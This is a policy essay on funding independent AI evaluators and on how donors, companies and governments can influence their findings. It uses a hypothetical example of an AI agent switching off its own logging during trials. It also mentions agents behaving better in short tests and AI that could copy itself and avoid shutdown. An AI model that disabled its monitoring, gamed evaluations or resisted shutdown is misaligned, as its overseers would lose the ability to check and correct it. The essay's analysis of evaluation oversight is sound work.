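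AI companies could set up a fund without waiting for legislation. In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund to which each leading company might give 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On their 2025 figures, a company that spent $19 billion would give about $10 million, and one that spent $100 billion would give $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first members together and provide the first money. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate those who work with a single company.

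Like the compulsory plan, the fund would have companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator, but a company could refuse to join, or could leave after a bad report. The proposal also invites philanthropists to contribute. If companies gave less than they had promised, the fund would probably ask philanthropists for more, and might end up depending on the donors it was meant to replace.

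Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts, partly solves the first problem. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years. Meta couldn't take the money back if it disliked a ruling. But the board depends on Meta to top up the trust, so its members may start to think about Meta's opinion as the money runs down, much as Hollin's director does in October. An AI company could reduce this pressure by topping up its trust several years before the money runs out.

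### What current laws and the White House accord require

No American law yet sends companies' fees through a pool of this kind. Illinois comes closest to making evaluation compulsory, but SB 315, its yearly audit law, still has companies pay their own auditors. An auditor that owns no shares in a company could still want the company to hire it again the next year.

California's SB 813 sets standards for AI evaluators but does not require companies to hire them. Evaluators that want to act as independent verification organizations (IVOs) will need a state designation by 2028, and to get it they must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". A related law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has a small pilot in which the state can select up to five IVOs, which at least takes the choice away from companies.

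The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further by requiring large developers to be assessed every six months by independent verification organizations that the Department of Commerce licenses. Frequent assessments would give evaluators a steady income and might let them rely less on donors. But if developers still chose among the licensed evaluators, the most lenient one could win the most work.

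Signatories of the White House accord pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. Six companies' promise to hire auditors by the end of the year follows from that pledge. Kalkar and colleagues warn that this voluntary arrangement could devalue independent verification. They are right to worry about the incentives, since a company that can choose its auditor, negotiate the fee and decide whether to renew the contract has all the powers that Gujarat took away from its factories.

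The European Union has more legal power over evaluations. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out when companies need an independent assessment, and the AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Under the second route, the evaluator is chosen by a public body that has no reason to want a particular company's product to look safe. The European AI Office has already shown it is willing to buy outside help by contracting with METR.

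### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

For now, companies that want outside evaluators often pay them directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would lead a team to test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year. That is 24 times what METR spent in 2024 and four times the largest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie suggested for their fund.

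Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc reported that the company preferred pooled or government money but paid Accenture itself because neither source existed yet. This is a fair reason for starting quickly but a weaker one for a five-year commitment, because Anthropic could have put some of the $1 billion into an irrevocable trust and let outside trustees choose the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie mention that competitors who pool money may raise antitrust concerns, but a trust funded by one company would largely avoid them.

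The best-known failure of company-paid evaluation is in finance. Before the 2008 crash, banks paid agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and agencies gave top ratings to investments full of risky loans. Kalkar and colleagues think AI evaluators could face the same pressure.

Accenture is better protected against losing a client than a small evaluator is. Its yearly revenue is roughly $70 billion, so it could lose $200 million from Anthropic without much trouble. Hollin spends only $10 million a year, so losing a $6 million-a-year contract would force it to dismiss most of its staff. But the people who run Accenture's evaluation business might care a great deal about keeping their largest client, even if losing it would barely affect the parent company.

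Accenture is also Anthropic's customer. Stanciuc reports that it is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it helps other businesses and governments adopt AI. If its evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture might have to explain to its clients why it used and recommended the product. A pooled fund could replace Anthropic's fees, but only a different evaluator, or a rule against evaluating one's own supplier, would remove this tie.

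The arrangements differ as much in who picks the evaluator as in who pays:

| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator or auditor | Who picks it | Compulsory for the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | The plant | Yes |
| Gujarat since 2015 | The plant, at a fixed price | Software, at random | Yes |
| American financial audits | The listed company | The listed company | Yes |
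| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | No |
| AI Assessment Fund | A fund, with money from AI companies and perhaps donors | The fund | No |
| Plan by Kalkar and colleagues | A fund, with money from AI companies | A committee | Yes |

### Government evaluators

A government can also employ evaluators itself. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, both test advanced models with public money. Neither has to rely on philanthropists or contracts from AI companies for funding.

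Public evaluators have had very unequal budgets. Britain set aside an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI institute. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, when METR alone spent $8.2 million. A legislature that wanted public evaluators to replace donors would have to spend far more than Congress allowed, and keep spending it after public attention had moved on. HEI's experience is discouraging because EPA has substantially cut its yearly contribution.

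Governments also have policies to defend, as campaigning donors do. Both institutes dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025. When it renamed its institute, the British government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US Commerce Department told CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, as well as test models. Later that year CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The tests may have been sound, but CAISI's department promotes American technology, so a sceptic in another country could distrust them for the same reason a critic of Doyle distrusts Hollin.

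Elections can change a government evaluator's direction suddenly, whereas a donor may hold the same views for decades. But voters can remove a government, which they can't do with a donor like Doyle, and legislators can question government officials in public.

Secrecy is another drawback. When the British institute published its first results in May 2024, it identified the five models only by colours, so readers couldn't tell which company's model had done badly. Officials may have good reasons to hide details that would help an attacker, and companies may share more with an agency that can keep secrets. But secrecy also lets a government hide results that embarrass it, and outsiders may be unable to tell why a report was withheld.

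Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the body that designates evaluators from political shifts, funding limits and government salary caps. They also say this body should not evaluate AI systems itself. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would make CAISI the main licensing body, which would conflict with that advice unless CAISI stopped doing its own tests. Otherwise, CAISI would license organisations whose results might contradict its own.

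Gujarat also shows the risk of relying on officials. Before the experiment, the pollution regulator thought the audits were unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator wasn't following them up. Public control of the money would have achieved little without a regulator that wanted to use the results.

### Where donors' influence could go

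Neither compulsory fees nor public money would replace donors immediately. If a fund paid Hollin $5 million a year on top of its existing $10 million budget, Doyle's share would fall from 40 to about 27 per cent. Hollin's director could then more easily risk annoying her, but she would still be a large donor. The fund's managers could refuse money to evaluators who accept gifts from people with a stake in the findings, though this might drive away the best evaluators while the fund was still small.

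Donors have also helped decide who is qualified. METR and Epoch AI grew with philanthropic money, and a new fund would have to hire from the organisations and people already in the field. If Doyle and donors like her had mainly supported researchers who expected disaster, a committee that ignored her opinion could still find that most qualified bidders expected disaster too. Grants for new entrants would help broaden the field, but experienced evaluators take years to train.

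Donors could then focus on the standards that evaluators apply. Suppose an official standard fails any agent that switches off its logging in more than 10 per cent of trials. By Hollin's figures, an agent fails at 15 per cent if the doubtful cases count, and passes at 7.5 per cent if they don't. Whoever writes the counting rule therefore decides the result for every evaluator that applies it, even those that have never taken a donation. A grant to the people who draft that rule could have more effect than a grant to Hollin.

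People from donor-funded organisations are already doing some of this drafting. Evaluators wrote AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and Transluce, recommend that philanthropists, companies and others pay for assessments of the auditors. Koivula, who helped propose the AI Assessment Fund, was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. FAR.AI's manipulation tests for the European AI Office show that even a regulator with its own budget may measure AI systems with tools that a donor chose to fund.

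These people may be the best qualified to write standards, and some have argued for rules that would make their own work harder. Legislators also have few alternatives. According to Kalkar and colleagues, many of the American bills note the lack of standards for AI systems and their evaluators, and rely on existing guidance from governments, standards bodies and academics. If donors withdrew, AI companies would certainly try to influence the standards, and they have more money than the donors do.

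Influence over standards is at least easier to see than influence over a researcher's judgement. A draft rule on doubtful cases would be public, and Norwell, Doyle and their opponents could argue about it before anyone knew which agents would fail. A Hollin researcher who decides such cases alone, after seeing the results, gives outsiders much less to dispute. For this to work, the drafters would have to disclose who pays them, as evaluators do, and publish their reasons for rejecting other versions.

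Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers, not evaluators, to decide which risks need independent checks. That would stop Doyle from setting the agenda through her grants to Hollin, but she could still spend the money on her campaign to try to persuade the lawmakers. The political groups that Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans fund would argue the opposite. This contest would be more open than a private grant, and voters could judge the outcome, but donors on both sides would still greatly influence what evaluators test.

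## Which safeguards block which kind of influence?

A compulsory fund would need legislation, but evaluators and donors could adopt many other safeguards now. No common safeguard blocks all five ways a donor can influence an evaluator. A donor can affect which evaluators get funded, which questions they study, how their staff interpret ambiguous results and how they publish those results. A donor can also influence an evaluator simply because the evaluator fears losing the grant.

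In the table, "yes" means a safeguard should remove most of a donor's influence through that channel. The ratings are judgements, and most of the evidence behind them comes from fields other than AI.

| Safeguard | Choice of evaluator | Choice of questions | Reading of results | Publication | Fear of losing money | Appearance | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No | No | No | No | No | Can help or hurt | Low | Good on trust, weak on bias |
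| Recusal | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Probably helps | Medium | Weak |
| Cap on any donor's share | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Probably helps | High while donors are few | Weak |
| Long unrestricted grants | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, until the last year | Little change | Low | Weak |
| Separate grantmaking body | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Helps if truly separate | Medium | Mixed |
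| Opposed co-funders | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Helps a lot | High | One long-lived case |
| Pooled fund | Depends who runs it | Depends who runs it | Partly | Partly | Yes | Depends who pays in | High | Strong for companies, weak for donors |
| Government evaluation | Officials choose | Officials choose | Partly | Officials choose | Yes, but budgets change | Depends on trust in government | High | Weak |
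| Outside replication | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Helps a lot | Medium to high | Good, from a few cases |

Disclosure blocks none of the channels of influence because it only informs readers. Margit Doyle's money puts the same pressure on Hollin whether or not Hollin publishes the amount, although having to publish it might make Hollin think harder before accepting the money.

Recusal works well for a Hollin researcher who owns Norwell shares, because a colleague can take over her work. It can't remove the influence of Doyle's money, because that money pays part of everyone's salary. Recusal may be more useful inside the donor's own organisation. At Coefficient Giving, staff disclose conflicts of interest, and its lawyers can recommend bringing in an independent reviewer or taking someone off a grant investigation. That helps with personal ties, but not with a policy aim that the whole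 organisation shares.

A long unrestricted grant lets the evaluator choose its questions and delays any worry about renewal. By Epoch AI's own list, about 93 per cent of the money it has received from Coefficient Giving since 2022 was for general support. But the large general gifts arrived 10 to 18 months apart, so if each had to last until the next, Epoch AI has never been far from needing a renewal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes twelve African projects that all relied on time-limited resources, such as research grants and computing credits. None documented a permanent evaluation team with its own computing power and a mandate of several years. Because none had long-term support, the twelve projects can't show whether longer grants would change an evaluator's findings.

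The evidence on separate grantmaking bodies is mixed. HEI's committees kept its sponsors out of the choice of studies, but the alcohol companies talked to the trial's planners before the intermediary foundation had any money. Strong evidence from Gujarat, where companies had been choosing and paying their own auditors, supports pooled funds. But a pool funded by like-minded donors and managed by people who share their views would keep most of the donors' influence.

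Government evaluation replaces the donor's preferences with those of officials. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that public evaluation should be insulated "by design and by law" from the organisations whose systems it covers. Public evaluation would need the same protection from ministers. According to Times Higher Education's *The UKRI-Donelan furore is a wake-up call on the politicisation of science*, British ministers blocked the person selected to run a public funder of social science because of his alleged left-wing politics.

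The funder's choice of evaluator is the hardest channel of influence to block. Hollin could combine a five-year unrestricted grant from Doyle with retesting by a rival, which would partly block the other four channels at a moderate cost. But both safeguards start after Doyle has picked Hollin, so blocking this channel would require someone other than Doyle to pick the evaluator.

### Grant terms for a donor who campaigns

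Because Doyle campaigns, her grant agreement with Hollin should bar her and her campaign staff from seeing drafts and guarantee that Hollin can publish whatever it finds. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) recommends that funders secure publication by contract "before findings exist to be suppressed". At that stage neither side knows whom the findings will embarrass, so both should find the clause easier to accept.

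Arnold Ventures, which has funded both ICER and a campaign for cheaper drugs, has grant terms that would make it hard for a grantee who followed them to bury a result the donor disliked. Its *Open Science Guidelines for Research Grants* asks researchers to register a detailed analysis plan in advance and to make their data, code and results open. Its *Evidence Evaluation RFP FAQs* tells applicants to choose one or two main outcomes and report them whether the effects are positive, negative or null. These terms don't stop a donor from asking to read a draft, so a ban on prior review needs its own clause.

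Exceptions can weaken such terms. In its *Intellectual Property Policy*, the MacArthur Foundation expects grantees to register impact studies, preferably before they collect data. It also allows limited or delayed publication to protect the "legitimate interests" of several parties, including other funders. If Hollin's agreement had an exception that broad, Doyle might argue that publishing a reassuring report in the week of the licensing vote would harm her legitimate interests. Hollin would do better to list the acceptable reasons for delay, such as a security flaw that Norwell has not yet fixed, and cap any delay at perhaps 90 days.

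A donor can also influence an evaluator through payment clauses. The Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions* for project grants makes payments depend partly on what the grantee achieves and on the foundation's approval of it. That is reasonable for, say, a vaccination programme, but a donor with a stake in a test result could use the same clause to withhold money. The Health Research Alliance (2020), a group of health research funders, explained that contract terms about "insufficient" progress are not meant to punish projects that find nothing. An evaluator shouldn't have to rely on a donor's intentions, so Doyle's agreement could state that Hollin earns each payment by completing the tests it planned, whatever the results.

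Donors sometimes get a say in hiring. The Charles Koch Foundation, whose founder also pays for free-market campaigning, once had agreements with George Mason University that let it help recommend candidates for the faculty posts it supported. The foundation says that the faculty were free to reject the candidates and rejected some, and that its current agreements contain no such terms. A right to recommend is much weaker than a right to appoint, but a candidate shortlisted because a donor likes his work still has an advantage over one who never hears about the job.

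### Separating evaluation from advocacy

Arnold Ventures assigns its evaluation work to an Evidence & Evaluation team, according to its *January 2026 Strengthening Evidence RFP* (2025). The call was open to studies in all areas of American policy, including those outside the donor's own focus areas. The *Strengthening Evidence RFP* particularly welcomed attempts to repeat earlier findings in new settings. A donor who wanted only evidence for its campaigns would have no reason to fund such broad work, although the team could still favor proposals that suit those campaigns.

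Doyle could likewise have one person choose evaluators and another run the licensing campaign, and forbid them to discuss unpublished findings or renewals with each other. But she would still employ both and could overrule either. The separation would be more convincing if she committed several years of evaluation money at once and let someone outside her organisation distribute it.

The simplest way for evaluators to keep policy work separate from their evaluations is to do none, as at Epoch AI. Epoch AI will still explain what a policy would do. For example, it might estimate how many developers a rule based on computing power would cover, and point out that keeping that number small would require a higher threshold, but it leaves the choice of threshold to legislators. Kalkar and colleagues draw a similar line in their plan, where findings are "evidence, not verdicts" and regulators, courts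 and insurers decide what to do about them.

The alternative is a separate policy arm. METR lists policy staff apart from its technical staff, but both work for the same organisation. Hollin could go further by giving its policy arm its own board and budget, and by sharing reports with it only once they are published. That would keep the people who recommend a licensing law from knowing or influencing what the testers are about to report. It would cost more, and readers might still see the two as one organisation because they have similar names and the same donors.

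### Fixing the method before the result

A registered plan limits the choices staff can make after they have seen what result each choice would produce. Arnold Ventures' *Pre-Analysis Plan Guidance* (2025) covers details such as how researchers will treat missing data and extreme values. Under the guidance, researchers should preferably not drop extreme values. If they do, they should confirm that the analysts didn't know which data came from people who had received the treatment.

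Hollin's plan for its 40 trials would need a rule for cases in which the agent might have had permission to switch off its logging. The rule could be to count them, leave them out or publish both rates. The plan would also set the rate at which Hollin would call the agent unsafe. With those decisions on record, nobody at Hollin could choose between 15 and 7.5 per cent based on how the number would look in the week of the vote.

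AI agents often do things that no plan anticipated, so Hollin would need to be free to change its methods as long as it recorded each change and the reason for it. Publishing a full plan in advance could also help Norwell prepare its agent for the test. Hollin could prevent this by giving the plan to an outside body that recorded the date, kept the plan secret and released it with the results. These steps would not help if Doyle had influenced the plan before Hollin registered it, so the ban on prior review should cover plans as well as drafts.

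### Critics chosen for disagreeing

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design or analyse a study together, often with a neutral referee. One of the best-known successes was about money and happiness. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as referee, and in 2023 they jointly reported that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people.

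An attempt to do the same for AI risk did not bring the sides much closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes months of discussion among 22 people. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about one point of the 20-point gap.

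Killingsworth and Kahneman had a dataset that could settle their dispute, while the AI groups disagreed about events decades away. An evaluator should therefore ask its critics to work on a narrow question. A researcher who opposes licensing could score Hollin's 40 trials without seeing Hollin's scores, and the report could print both sets. The critic would need the same access to the records as Hollin, a fee that didn't depend on agreeing with Hollin, and the right to publish a dissent. Hollin would also have to choose a critic whom opponents of licensing respect, because a mild critic wouldn't persuade them.

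### Measuring dependence on one donor

Suppose one donor provides 60 per cent of an evaluator's income and four others provide 10 per cent each. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares, which here is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40. It would be 1 with a single donor and 0.20 with five equal donors. Dividing 1 by 0.40 gives 2.5, so this evaluator has five donors, but its income is as concentrated as if it came from two and a half equal ones.

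Now suppose the evaluator caps each donor's share of its income at 25 per cent. If the four small donors still give $4 million between them, the largest can give only $1.33 million, and total income falls by almost half. To keep its full budget, the evaluator would have to find another $3.5 million, perhaps from seven new donors giving $500,000 each.

| | Yearly income | Largest share | Index | Reserves to cover a year without the largest donor |
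|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $10 million | 60% | 0.40 | 7.2 months of spending |
| 25% cap, no new donors | $5.33 million | 25% | 0.20 | 3 months of spending |
| 25% cap, seven new donors | $10 million | 25% | 0.12 | 3 months of spending |

The last column is the largest donor's share multiplied by the 12 months the evaluator might need to replace that funding. The evaluator would need to hold $6 million in reserve without a cap, or $2.5 million with the cap and the new donors. In 2024 METR's income exceeded its spending by $5.4 million, or nearly eight months of spending at that year's rate, though its spending has probably grown since.

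Readers need to know the largest donor's share as well as the concentration index. If Doyle gives Hollin 40 per cent of its funding and ten other donors give 6 per cent each, the index is 0.196, slightly below the 0.2 of an evaluator with five equal donors. But Hollin would lose 40 per cent of its funding if Doyle left, twice the share the other evaluator would lose if one of its donors left.

The effect of a cap also depends on which year's income it is based on. The Science Media Centre, a British press office that helps journalists find scientific experts, limits each institution's contribution to 5 per cent of the centre's income in the previous year. Its *funding* page lists an income of £784,201 for 2023–24 and a limit of £40,000 for the following year. If the evaluator in the example based its 25 per cent cap on the previous year's income and found no new money, its largest donor could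 give $2.5 million in the first year. That would still be 38 per cent of the reduced total, so the cap would take several years to have its full effect.

Financial auditors work under tighter limits, though theirs concern clients who pay fees. ICAEW's *Fees charged to audit clients* describes a threshold of 15 per cent of an auditor's fees for dependence on a client of particular public interest, such as a listed company. If the dependence lasts beyond a set period, the auditor must give up the client, according to IESBA's *Final Pronouncement*, a summary of revisions to the profession's international ethics code. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI auditors may need a higher threshold because there are so few leading AI companies. An auditor that took no more than 15 per cent of its fees from each client would need at least seven clients.

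### When five donors count as one

Suppose five donors each give an evaluator 20 per cent of its income. The index is 0.20, and no donor exceeds the 25 per cent cap. But if all five follow the same adviser, and the adviser decides the evaluator has become a poor use of money, the evaluator could lose its whole budget in one year. For judging that risk, the five count as one donor, and the index is 1.

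Bank regulators deal with the same problem. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures*, an international standard, caps a bank's exposure to one borrower or other business partner, or to a connected group of them, at 25 per cent of the bank's core capital. The Committee's *Large exposures* rules treat two partners as connected if one controls the other, or if one's financial trouble would probably spread to the other. One sign that it would spread is that both rely on the same main source of funding and have no alternative.

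An evaluator could similarly ask whether one donor's departure would make another's more likely. In the 60 per cent example, if the four small donors share an adviser, they count as one donor giving 40 per cent, and the index rises from 0.40 to 0.52. If the largest donor uses that adviser too, the index is 1.

Donors who care about AI often draw on the same advice. Cari Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, that she and Dustin Moskovitz always meant Coefficient Giving's research and recommendations to be available to other donors with similar principles. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from such donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of who gives money in the field, reports that a new fund called Lightcone Commons started with money from Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and others. An evaluator with grants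 from Lightcone Commons, Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund would list three funders, but most of the money might come from two fortunes.

Five donors who share an adviser do not necessarily count as one, because each can still make up their own mind. Similarly, banks can argue that two connected partners should count separately if one could survive the other's failure, and they must look closely for financial links only when a partner accounts for more than 5 per cent of core capital. An evaluator could also check only donors who provide more than 5 per cent of its funding, asking each who recommended the grant and whether they would keep giving if that adviser changed its mind.

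Several public research councils used to fund the Science Media Centre separately. Since 2019 they have paid through one umbrella body, UK Research and Innovation, whose combined contribution exceeds the centre's 5 per cent cap. The centre made an exception for it, and another for the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity. The councils' money came from the same government before 2019 too, so the funding was probably already concentrated before the single payment made this visible.

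A test based on departures would still miss unconnected donors who want the same thing. *Science Media Centre*, a page on Powerbase, a website critical of the centre, quotes the academic David Miller's complaint that 70 per cent of the centre's money came from business, even though no single source gave more than 5 per cent. A drug company wouldn't stop paying because a food company did, yet both might welcome press coverage that was sceptical of regulation.

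### What strict separation costs

The most obvious objection to a cap is that few donors pay for this work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving provided about $400 million of the roughly $554 million that the main AI safety funders gave in 2025, or 72 per cent. Treating the whole field as one evaluator gives an index of about 0.54, worse than in the 60 per cent example. These figures are partly guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders also give to each other.

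A strict cap would come close to shutting down Epoch AI. Its listed gifts from other funders since 2022 total about $2.2 million. Leaving aside small gifts and contracts, a 25 per cent cap would have limited Coefficient Giving to about $740,000 instead of the $47.8 million it gave. A smaller Epoch AI might have been more independent, but it could hardly have done the same work.

The donor base may be widening. By the bulletin's estimates, Coefficient Giving's share will fall to a little over half in 2026. But one of the largest new sources is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and will give an estimated $250 million. An evaluator that tests OpenAI's models would replace one kind of conflict of interest with another if it took that money.

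A low cap on each donor's share can sometimes make fundraising easier. When the Science Media Centre was starting out, its director asked each donor for a fairly small sum and got donations from about half of those she approached, according to Times Higher Education's *Research Intelligence*. But the centre appealed to universities, publishers, charities and companies across all of science, whereas the bulletin lists only eleven AI safety funders. Under a 5 per cent cap, those eleven could supply at most 55 per cent of an evaluator's budget. METR has found other supporters, including Pew and Packard, which suggests that a looser cap, phased in over several years, would be realistic for some evaluators.

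Strict rules can also exclude the people who know most. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI, and note that many experts own shares in the companies that build it. Their proposal would bar an audit's leader from owning shares in the audited company but let other team members own them if they disclose it. It would also let someone who had recently left the company work as a subcontractor on a specific technical task. The leader might then become a figurehead while an expert with a conflict of interest does the real work, so Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring leaders to sign the findings.

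Limited funding makes this shortage worse. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has written that METR's main constraint is hiring excellent researchers. She says it competes for them with AI companies whose pay is "skyrocketing", and that fundraising limits how many it can recruit. If METR turned away a large gift to satisfy a cap, it might have to go without a researcher who would have noticed a flaw in a company's safety argument. A less capable evaluator can be wrong more often than a slightly biased one, and its mistakes may favour the company, since poor tests tend to miss dangers.

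Silence on policy can waste knowledge in a similar way. Suppose the licensing bill would fail any agent that switches off its logging in more than 10 per cent of trials, and Hollin's staff know that agents behave much better in short trials than in long ones. Norwell could then pass by asking for short trials. If Hollin never comments on legislation, legislators might not hear about this at all, or might hear about it only from Doyle's campaign, which may exaggerate it. Hollin could instead answer technical questions from any legislator in writing and publish the answers, so both sides could check that it had told them the same thing.
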